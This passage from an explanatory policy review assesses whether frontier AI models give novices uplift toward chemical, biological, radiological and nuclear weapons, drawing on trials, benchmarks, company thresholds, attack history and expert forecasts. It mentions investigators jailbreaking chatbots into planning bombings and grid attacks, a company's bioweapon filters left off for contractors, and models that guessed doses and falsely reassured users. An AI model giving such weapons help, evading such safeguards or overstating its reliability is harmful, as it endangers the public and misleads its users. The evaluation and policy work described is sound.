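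The model group did better on easier measures. On one basic technique, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

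Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than the main measure because they devised the analysis after the trial. Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, likewise describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

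Models that outscore experts on written tests helped these novices surprisingly little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show the hand movements involved. On the task that needed the most technical design work, the models often gave wrong details, which a beginner may not notice. Two-fifths of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work to one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

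Earlier laboratory trials were very small. In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, announced work with OpenAI and noted that previous experiments had focused on written tasks. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, the Los Alamos pilot trial had five people in each group, and its results tended to favour the model. An Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

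Even the trial with 153 people was easier for participants than a real attempt would be for an attacker. Participants had an equipped laboratory and the supplies they needed, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

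### What a null result can rule out

A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. It also depends on how often people succeed without help.

Suppose researchers give ten novices a model and another ten only the internet, and the model triples a novice's true chance of success from 10% to 30%. The researchers call a result significant if a useless model would produce a result at least as favourable less than 5% of the time. If nobody in the internet-only group succeeds, at least four people with the model must succeed for the result to be significant. If one person in the internet-only group succeeds, at least six with the model must.

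If the true success rate is 10% with the internet alone and 30% with the model, the trial has about a 14% chance of producing such a result. Roughly six trials in seven would therefore report no significant difference, even though the model had tripled the success rate. The table shows how the chance grows with the size of the effect, with the internet-only rate held at 10%.

| True success rate with the model | Chance that the trial finds a significant difference |
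|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 70% | 82% |

A null result from this trial would be fairly good evidence that the model does not raise the success rate to 70%, but almost no evidence about whether it triples the rate to 30%. The researchers would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the tripling.

Hong and colleagues had more than that, but their trial still had low power because the tasks were much harder than they expected. They had planned for core success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. They calculate that, at that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

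The trial's main result is therefore compatible with a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models from mid-2025 may have cut novices' success by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase, but it doesn't rule out a doubling, which would matter a great deal if the product were a weapon that could start a pandemic.

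### Amazon's trial of all four kinds of weapon

The trial by Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, was far larger than earlier ones and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tested a frontier model before its release, with 527 novices writing attack plans and 67 experts grading them.

Gupta and colleagues first defined a novice. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. For nuclear weapons, there was no minimum, and participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they could not turn a model's advice into action, and experts because they could already plan an attack without a model. A trial that included many complete beginners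 would probably find less uplift.

They also set a minimum size for an attack. Each chemical, biological or radiological scenario aimed at no fewer than 100 casualties, and the nuclear scenario was about acquiring and smuggling material for a weapon. Participants received a target, a limited budget and a profile of the imaginary attacker. They then had to plan each stage, from getting resources to carrying out the attack. The researchers assigned people to three groups for each kind of weapon:

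- a crossover group, which wrote plans without the model on one day and revised them with it on another;
- a control group, which only wrote plans without the model;
- a treatment group, which had the model from the start.

This design separates two ways a model might help. *Generative uplift* is the improvement when people use the model to write a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model. *Revisionist uplift* is the improvement when people use the model to rework an existing plan. The researchers measured it by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision. A model might be good at filling gaps in a plan but poor at starting one, or the reverse.

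A weakness of the revision test is that no group revised its plans without the model. People in the crossover group had four more hours on the second day, so any improvement may have come partly from the extra time and a fresh look at the plan.

Technical and operational experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model, and staff removed remarks that revealed its use. The researchers would call uplift "material" only if a difference was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale (such as ten percentage points on an estimate from 0 to 100%), and appeared in both the generative and revisionist comparisons. These conditions make a false finding of uplift unlikely but increase the chance of missing a real effect.

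Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The table also shows the share of the model's instruction that experts rated at least equal to an expert's, and the experts' estimate of the chance that model-assisted plans would deliver the weapon. The last column shows the success rate the researchers took from records of past plots and thefts.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical benchmark |
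|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (delivery of material) | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical row shows that a model can teach very well without producing uplift. The model often explained chemistry as well as an expert teacher would, but the plans people wrote with its help were not materially better than those written with a search engine. Such a model might meet SB 53's "expert-level" test but not the test in Executive Order 14110.

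The radiological finding also warrants some caution. Gupta and colleagues describe the effect mainly as generative uplift in the technical quality of plans, which fits poorly with their rule that both comparisons must show the effect. Technical experts gave plans written with the model from the start an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, but gave revised plans only 17%. The historical benchmark for radiological weapons was also very low, based on three successes in 42 plots. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed it easily.

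Amazon then trained the model on examples designed to reduce the radiological uplift and strengthened the system that filters its conversations. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. The trial had let the company find and fix the problem before release, without an attack or an injured plaintiff to reveal it. This is the strongest practical argument for such trials, although all the evidence comes from the developer and its contractor.

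### Safeguards and newer models

Researchers can leave a model's safeguards on if they want to learn what an ordinary user would get, but they need to switch them off to learn what the model could do for someone who jailbreaks it, steals its weights or retrains a downloaded copy. Amazon's successful retest covers a model with its filters in place. Someone who stole the weights would not face those filters, though the extra training would still have some effect.

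Models also change faster than researchers can publish. The laboratory trial with 153 people ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models even during the trial's eight weeks. The results reflect the models of mid-2025 and how skillfully people used them then.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported two further trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, people used a model to write a virology protocol. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, so differences of about one failure may be mostly noise. In the other trial, experts judged no plan to be both greatly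 improved by the model and likely to succeed.

The latest trial appeared in November 2026, when Reflection AI, an American developer, was about to publish the weights of its Beam model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how 20 people with no scientific education spent five hours planning laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 out of 100, and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero.

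Reflection AI concluded from these scores that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. At most, it is weak evidence that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3, since only 20 people took part. The participants were complete beginners of the kind Amazon's researchers excluded, which may explain why most of them scored zero.

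One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection AI reasonably treats this person as an outlier who distorts the average. For weapons risk, though, the outlier may matter more than the average, because an attack needs only one novice who does unusually well. A trial with ten people in each group is very unlikely to detect a kind of help that only one in a thousand users gets from a model.

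Anthropic is no longer waiting for a decisive trial. It already treats several of its models as able to give people with a basic technical background significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a September 2026 outside assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The company's assessments now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers urged Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

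## Tests of the models and the developers' own danger levels

Trials with human participants take months, and Anthropic alone released major models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026. Before release, developers mostly test the model itself. They give it questions and long tasks, and ask specialists to work with it and rate how much it helps. Each company then compares the results with danger levels it has written for itself.

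### Question sets and long tasks

The simplest test is a multiple-choice exam, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which the Center for AI Safety and its partners published in 2024. Its 3,668 questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security. It is called a proxy because it tests knowledge close to weapons work but leaves out the most sensitive material. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly that year, which left little room to measure improvement in later models.

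The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio, is much harder. It covers practical laboratory problems, and test-takers must pick out every correct statement in a list, so lucky guesses are rare. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in April 2025.

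More recent models score higher still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%, about 2.6 times the experts' average. Small differences between models mean little, however, because a new version of the test can reverse them. On Anthropic's old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the recently updated version, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%.

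Anthropic calls a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) notable once it matches the experts' average. A model well below that mark would probably be a poor virology tutor, so the test could once provide some reassurance. Leading models now score far above the experts' average, so the test can't rule out danger. It also doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

Long-form tasks are closer to an attacker's work because the model must work through a complex design from start to finish. Anthropic uses two and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

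A third automated test concerns how DNA suppliers screen orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, whereas Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" is all ten. The company puts little weight on this result, warning that the automatic grader may fail designs that would work and pass others that wouldn't. It plans to retire the test.

Refusals can lower scores, as in trials with people, so developers test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

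### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and then rate how much it contributed. Anthropic's scale for this contribution, called uplift, runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few experts and such wide disagreement, the result can depend on who is chosen.

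The results also depended on who was using the model. Experts rated the scenarios they had developed with it as largely feasible, but the plans of Anthropic's science fellows, who followed similar instructions, were only marginally feasible. The model was sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more, gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others built them into their plans. This probably helps explain why models that outscored virologists on the VCT gave novices so little help in the laboratory.

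Anthropic also tested whether a model could replace the very best specialists, using a defensive problem about a crop disease. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a research plan. The two teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher than the three without. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this couldn't be checked because every team had the model.

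### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's lower threshold, called CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The company gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. The equivalent threshold in 2025 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

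This wording leaves a lot to judgement. If a model raised a science graduate's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2%, it would double the chance, but 98 out of 100 such graduates would still fail. It is unclear under the threshold whether that counts as significant help.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar levels.

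| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using known chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
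| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | CBRN uplift level 1: help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |

None of these definitions quantifies the help a model must give. OpenAI's has the clearest baseline. It compares every model with the tools available in 2021, so it counts help that has built up over several generations of models. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, so applying it requires estimating both how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them.

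### The models that reached the lower level

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Anthropic model to trigger the lower level's safeguards, which Anthropic's *System card* (2025) calls ASL-3. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a web browser and other tools. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

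Later decisions increasingly concerned the next level up. When Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 in November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called it "a non-trivial decision" and noted that the company was already preparing for ASL-4. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and on 22 September it did the same for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which included a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

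A model that reaches CB-1 can still go on sale. Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous conversations as they happen, pays outsiders to find ways round its safeguards, and guards the weights against theft. It also sells the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

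Safeguards can fail even when a model is classified correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested its models. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody at the company was reviewing dangerous conversations there. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers whom CB-1 describes.

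Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low, and said it was now more likely that other failures of this kind existed.

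### The higher level and its new wording

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers trying to develop novel weapons. The new one applies only if the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. This is a harder test to meet, because a model could halve a scientist's workload without being able to replace the scientist.

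Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to company terms, records that Anthropic considered this a clarification that left the substance unchanged. The company's August 2026 risk report makes that hard to accept. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in the report that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, such models would come close to meeting the old one.

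The new wording is reasonable, because world-class expertise may well be the main obstacle to a novel weapon. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that it covers only one route to such a weapon. A model might, for example, speed up a competent team so much that the team no longer needed a star scientist. He expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to act with caution if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would rather companies kept to their thresholds even when that seems pointless, because the thresholds were originally meant to secure agreement on a response before commercial pressure arose.

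In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another defensive exercise, in which graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

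Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but calls such assessments "a function of vibes", since Anthropic did not say what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The time saved jumped from 8.4 to 15 days, and if the next model saves 30, the definition gives no way to tell whether it has become a substitute for an expert.

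### How a company's threshold becomes law

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own thresholds, then requires it to comply with the framework that contains them. Anthropic includes CB-1 and CB-2 in both its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The company's own phrase about basic technical backgrounds therefore has legal force in California.

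The state could most easily enforce a promise triggered by a classification the developer has already made. If a developer said that a model had reached CB-1 and then failed to apply the safeguards its framework promised for that level, the attorney general could cite both the classification and the promise. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had wrongly placed a model below a threshold, because the state would have to show that the model gave "significant" help, and even a laboratory trial with 153 people could not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

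Anthropic largely avoids this difficulty for CB-1 because it applies the safeguards without waiting for proof. For CB-2, it relies on its own finding that the model falls short of that level.

### How good the frameworks are

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the published frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall came from missing measures that at least one developer had already adopted.

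All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A measurable limit might be that a model must not add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Outsiders could then ask for the calculation and notice if the company later raised the limit to 1 in 10,000. The estimate would still be very uncertain, because there is no long record of such attacks.

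Many frameworks also leave important decisions open. A company may promise only that it "may consider" pausing development, without saying who decides. Some companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the use of internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

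These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer could score well with a detailed document it ignores, or badly with a vague one despite being careful in practice. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria build on an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field and that flexible language may be sensible while the science is uncertain. They still conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's internal planning than for holding it to account, which is what SB 53 uses them for. Anthropic's score is now out of date because the company replaced its policy in February 2026.

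Outsiders also need to know how a developer ran its tests, because otherwise they can't tell whether one company's model is safer than another's or was given an easier test. Gupta and colleagues cite a review called STREAM, which found that no developer's report on a model met a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. They add that red-teaming can show that a model can give a dangerous answer, but not that it reliably helps ordinary novices.

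The developer also has a financial interest in releasing the model, yet it writes the threshold, chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. Outside testing only partly solves this. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested Opus 5.5 before release, but its work concerned AI research and was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

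Anthropic partly agrees with the doubts about its tests. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats its strongest models as if they do. According to AiNews, the company acknowledged in version 3.0 of its policy that it was increasingly uncertain about measuring thresholds, particularly in biology. It responded by committing to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside expert review under certain conditions. In its August 2026 report, it disclosed that its own filters had failed, which suggests that the reports are more than advertising. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review of these reports, but it had not done so by the time the August report appeared.

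## The record of past attacks and the forecasts of experts

Past attacks give some evidence of how many people would try to use a model in an attack and how often they would succeed, which tests of the model can't show. People outside governments have often used chemical weapons on a small scale but have rarely caused mass casualties with any CBRN weapon.

### Many plots, few mass casualties

Most of the historical benchmarks in Amazon's trial come from the POICN database (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors). The table gives the counts Gupta and colleagues took from it. They left out vague plots and cases in which someone had a weapon only to make threats.

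| Weapon | Plots | Plots in which someone used the agent | Plots with 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 0 |

Only about one in twenty uses of a chemical agent caused 100 casualties. Four biological plots caused ten or more, and the worst radiological case caused 50. The biological count doesn't include a 1984 attack in Oregon in which members of a religious commune made 751 people ill with salmonella but killed no one.

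Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had far more resources than the lone attacker in most scenarios, including trained scientists, ample money and its own chemical plant. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. The toll could have been much higher, but the sect never managed to mass-produce sarin. It also prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, with impure sarin and a crude method of release. Its biological programme failed, and although members tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, investigators know of nobody who fell ill as a result.

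The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, acted alone in sending them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill and the material. His method probably limited the deaths more than any lack of ability did, since the letters contained warnings, and some included advice to take antibiotics.

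Less skilled attackers usually fail earlier. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), an article for the extremism research network GNET, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the poison was very impure. Others are caught while still collecting materials. *Chemical Terrorism* (National Academies, 2024), a review of US strategy, describes a Californian who had obtained cyanide and the raw material for a toxin, and tried to buy other poisons on an online black market, before the FBI intervened in 2014.

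### Which limits a model could ease

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) examines lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. It identifies three ways AI could help them: finding a suitable virus, coaching them through laboratory work, and helping them plan an operation that avoids the police and DNA-order screening.

Coaching would address lack of skill, the most common cause of failure. It might have helped Aum more than it would help a novice, because the sect's scientists had equipment and years to experiment but could hardly ask outsiders why their biological work kept failing. Most trials and legal tests focus on novices, so they could miss how much a model helps a trained group that is stuck.

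A model can't supply materials, although it might suggest where to get them. It could replace some knowledgeable accomplices, leaving fewer people who might go to the police. If the sender of the anthrax letters was an expert with a laboratory, a model would have been little help to him.

### Suspects who used chatbots

Extremist groups used AI mainly for propaganda until recently, according to the German broadcaster DW. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a shift towards planning and research. The group Tech Against Terrorism has more than 30 cases in its incident tracker, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026). The best-known cases involve ordinary explosives:

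- The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025 had asked a chatbot about explosives and local gun shops, according to Redland Strategies' *The Radicalization Pipeline We Are Not Talking About*.
- A bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed one person in May 2025. The AI Incident Database lists it as a case of alleged chatbot research into explosives, and links to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025).
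- A man accused of building seven bombs in New York told investigators that he had used AI tools to research chemical combinations, according to court documents described in Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot*.
- Indian investigators allege that a member of a bomb-making cell consulted ChatGPT. Small Wars Journal (2026) treats this as a documented case, but its source is a charge sheet, which contains accusations that a court has yet to test.

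The evidence that chatbots played a part in the Las Vegas and Palm Springs explosions comes mainly from investigators and prosecutors. Instructions for making explosives were online long before ChatGPT, and none of this evidence establishes that the bombers would have failed without a chatbot.

In other cases the chatbot had even less to do with making a weapon. Landymore's *Suspect Fantasized About Arson on ChatGPT Before Setting Deadly Fire* reports that the man accused of starting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, which killed 12 people, allegedly used ChatGPT to create pictures of burning forests and cities. A man charged with murdering two students in Florida had asked it about guns and the disposal of bodies, according to court records cited in AM 920 The Answer's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing*. Violence of this kind has led to lawsuits against OpenAI, but it is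 weak evidence about weapons of mass destruction. A North Carolina case in which a woman allegedly researched lethal combinations of prescription drugs to kill her husband is also weak evidence, because it involved poison but only one intended victim (NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025)).

The nearest biological case is ambiguous. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic accepted that such work could also lead to better vaccines. A terrorist is unlikely to apply for scientific funding, though a government weapons programme might disguise its work as ordinary research. The company did not name the person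 or group behind the request.

Tests show that a determined user can still get dangerous help. In November 2026, Meyer reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had persuaded ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. Alexe describes a New York Times report that chatbots gave biosecurity experts detailed suggestions for obtaining, assembling and releasing pathogens. Neither exercise involved carrying out a plan.

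AI has not helped cause mass casualties in any publicly documented CBRN attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come.

### Why a clean record proves little

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the clean record covers four years. Suppose AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *λ* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is

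*e*^(−*λT*).

The 95% upper bound is the yearly attack rate, *λ*, at which four years without an attack would have only a 5% chance. Setting *e*^(−4*λ*) equal to 0.05 gives *λ* = ln(20)/4, or about 3/4 of an attack per year. Four years without an attack therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an average of almost three attacks every four years.

| True average rate | Chance of four years without an attack |
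|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 96% |
| One every 10 years | 67% |
| One every 4 years | 37% |
| Three every 4 years | 5% |

The record slightly favours the lower rates. Someone who began by thinking one attack per decade and one per century equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of about 59%. It would take 300 years without an attack to bring the upper bound on the rate down to one per century.

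Even this calculation overstates how informative the record is, because it treats the chatbots of 2022 as equal to those of 2026. Anthropic first applied its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025, and counting only the year and a half since then raises the upper bound to about two attacks a year. The leading companies were also blocking many dangerous requests during that time, so the record can't show what would have happened with unprotected models. It also doesn't show that the safeguards worked, since there might have been no attacks without them.

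### What forecasters expect

With so little evidence from attacks, researchers have asked specialists to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities. The table shows the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

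| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaking, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove most of the added risk. At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths cost $1 trillion, so reducing the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% is worth at least $8.5 billion a year. Part of this benefit would come from screening by DNA suppliers rather than from rules for AI developers.

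These figures are less precise than they look. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus would be a much more direct danger than a high score on a written test, yet the median expert assigned it a slightly lower risk. Some of the experts came from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the danger seriously.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers therefore imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. A second survey, which began after o3's result, found a median of only 0.3% for an almost identical outcome. Different people took part, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the test score mattered less than the first group thought.

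The second survey also compared forecasts with a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, did best.

| | Success with internet only | Success with models as well |
|---|---|---|
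| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Specialists had expected AI to take longer to pass a virology test than it did. Virologists also greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, though, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

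After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the overall risk, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles.

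Generalists don't always give lower estimates than specialists. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave lower probabilities than specialists for most biological catastrophes but a slightly higher one for a natural pandemic (1% against 0.85%). In the 2025 study, the two groups gave similar answers about AI. In the second survey, individuals disagreed much more than the group medians suggest. The middle half of the first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

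Righetti's model shows where such disagreements come from. He multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. In his main scenario, AI lets another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

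Much of the uncertainty is about intent. Righetti assumes that, without AI, about three in every 100 million capable graduates would attempt an attack in a given year. If all his figures for attempts were ten times too low, the risk would be about ten times higher, and no test of an AI model could reveal the mistake.

Vague questions make forecasts even harder to judge. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. POICN records enough small chemical attacks that the 50% figure means little unless the question sets a minimum size.

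These estimates are too uncertain to set a precise budget for safeguards. They are more useful for comparing policies, because the same people judged the risk with and without each one.

### What the official reviews found

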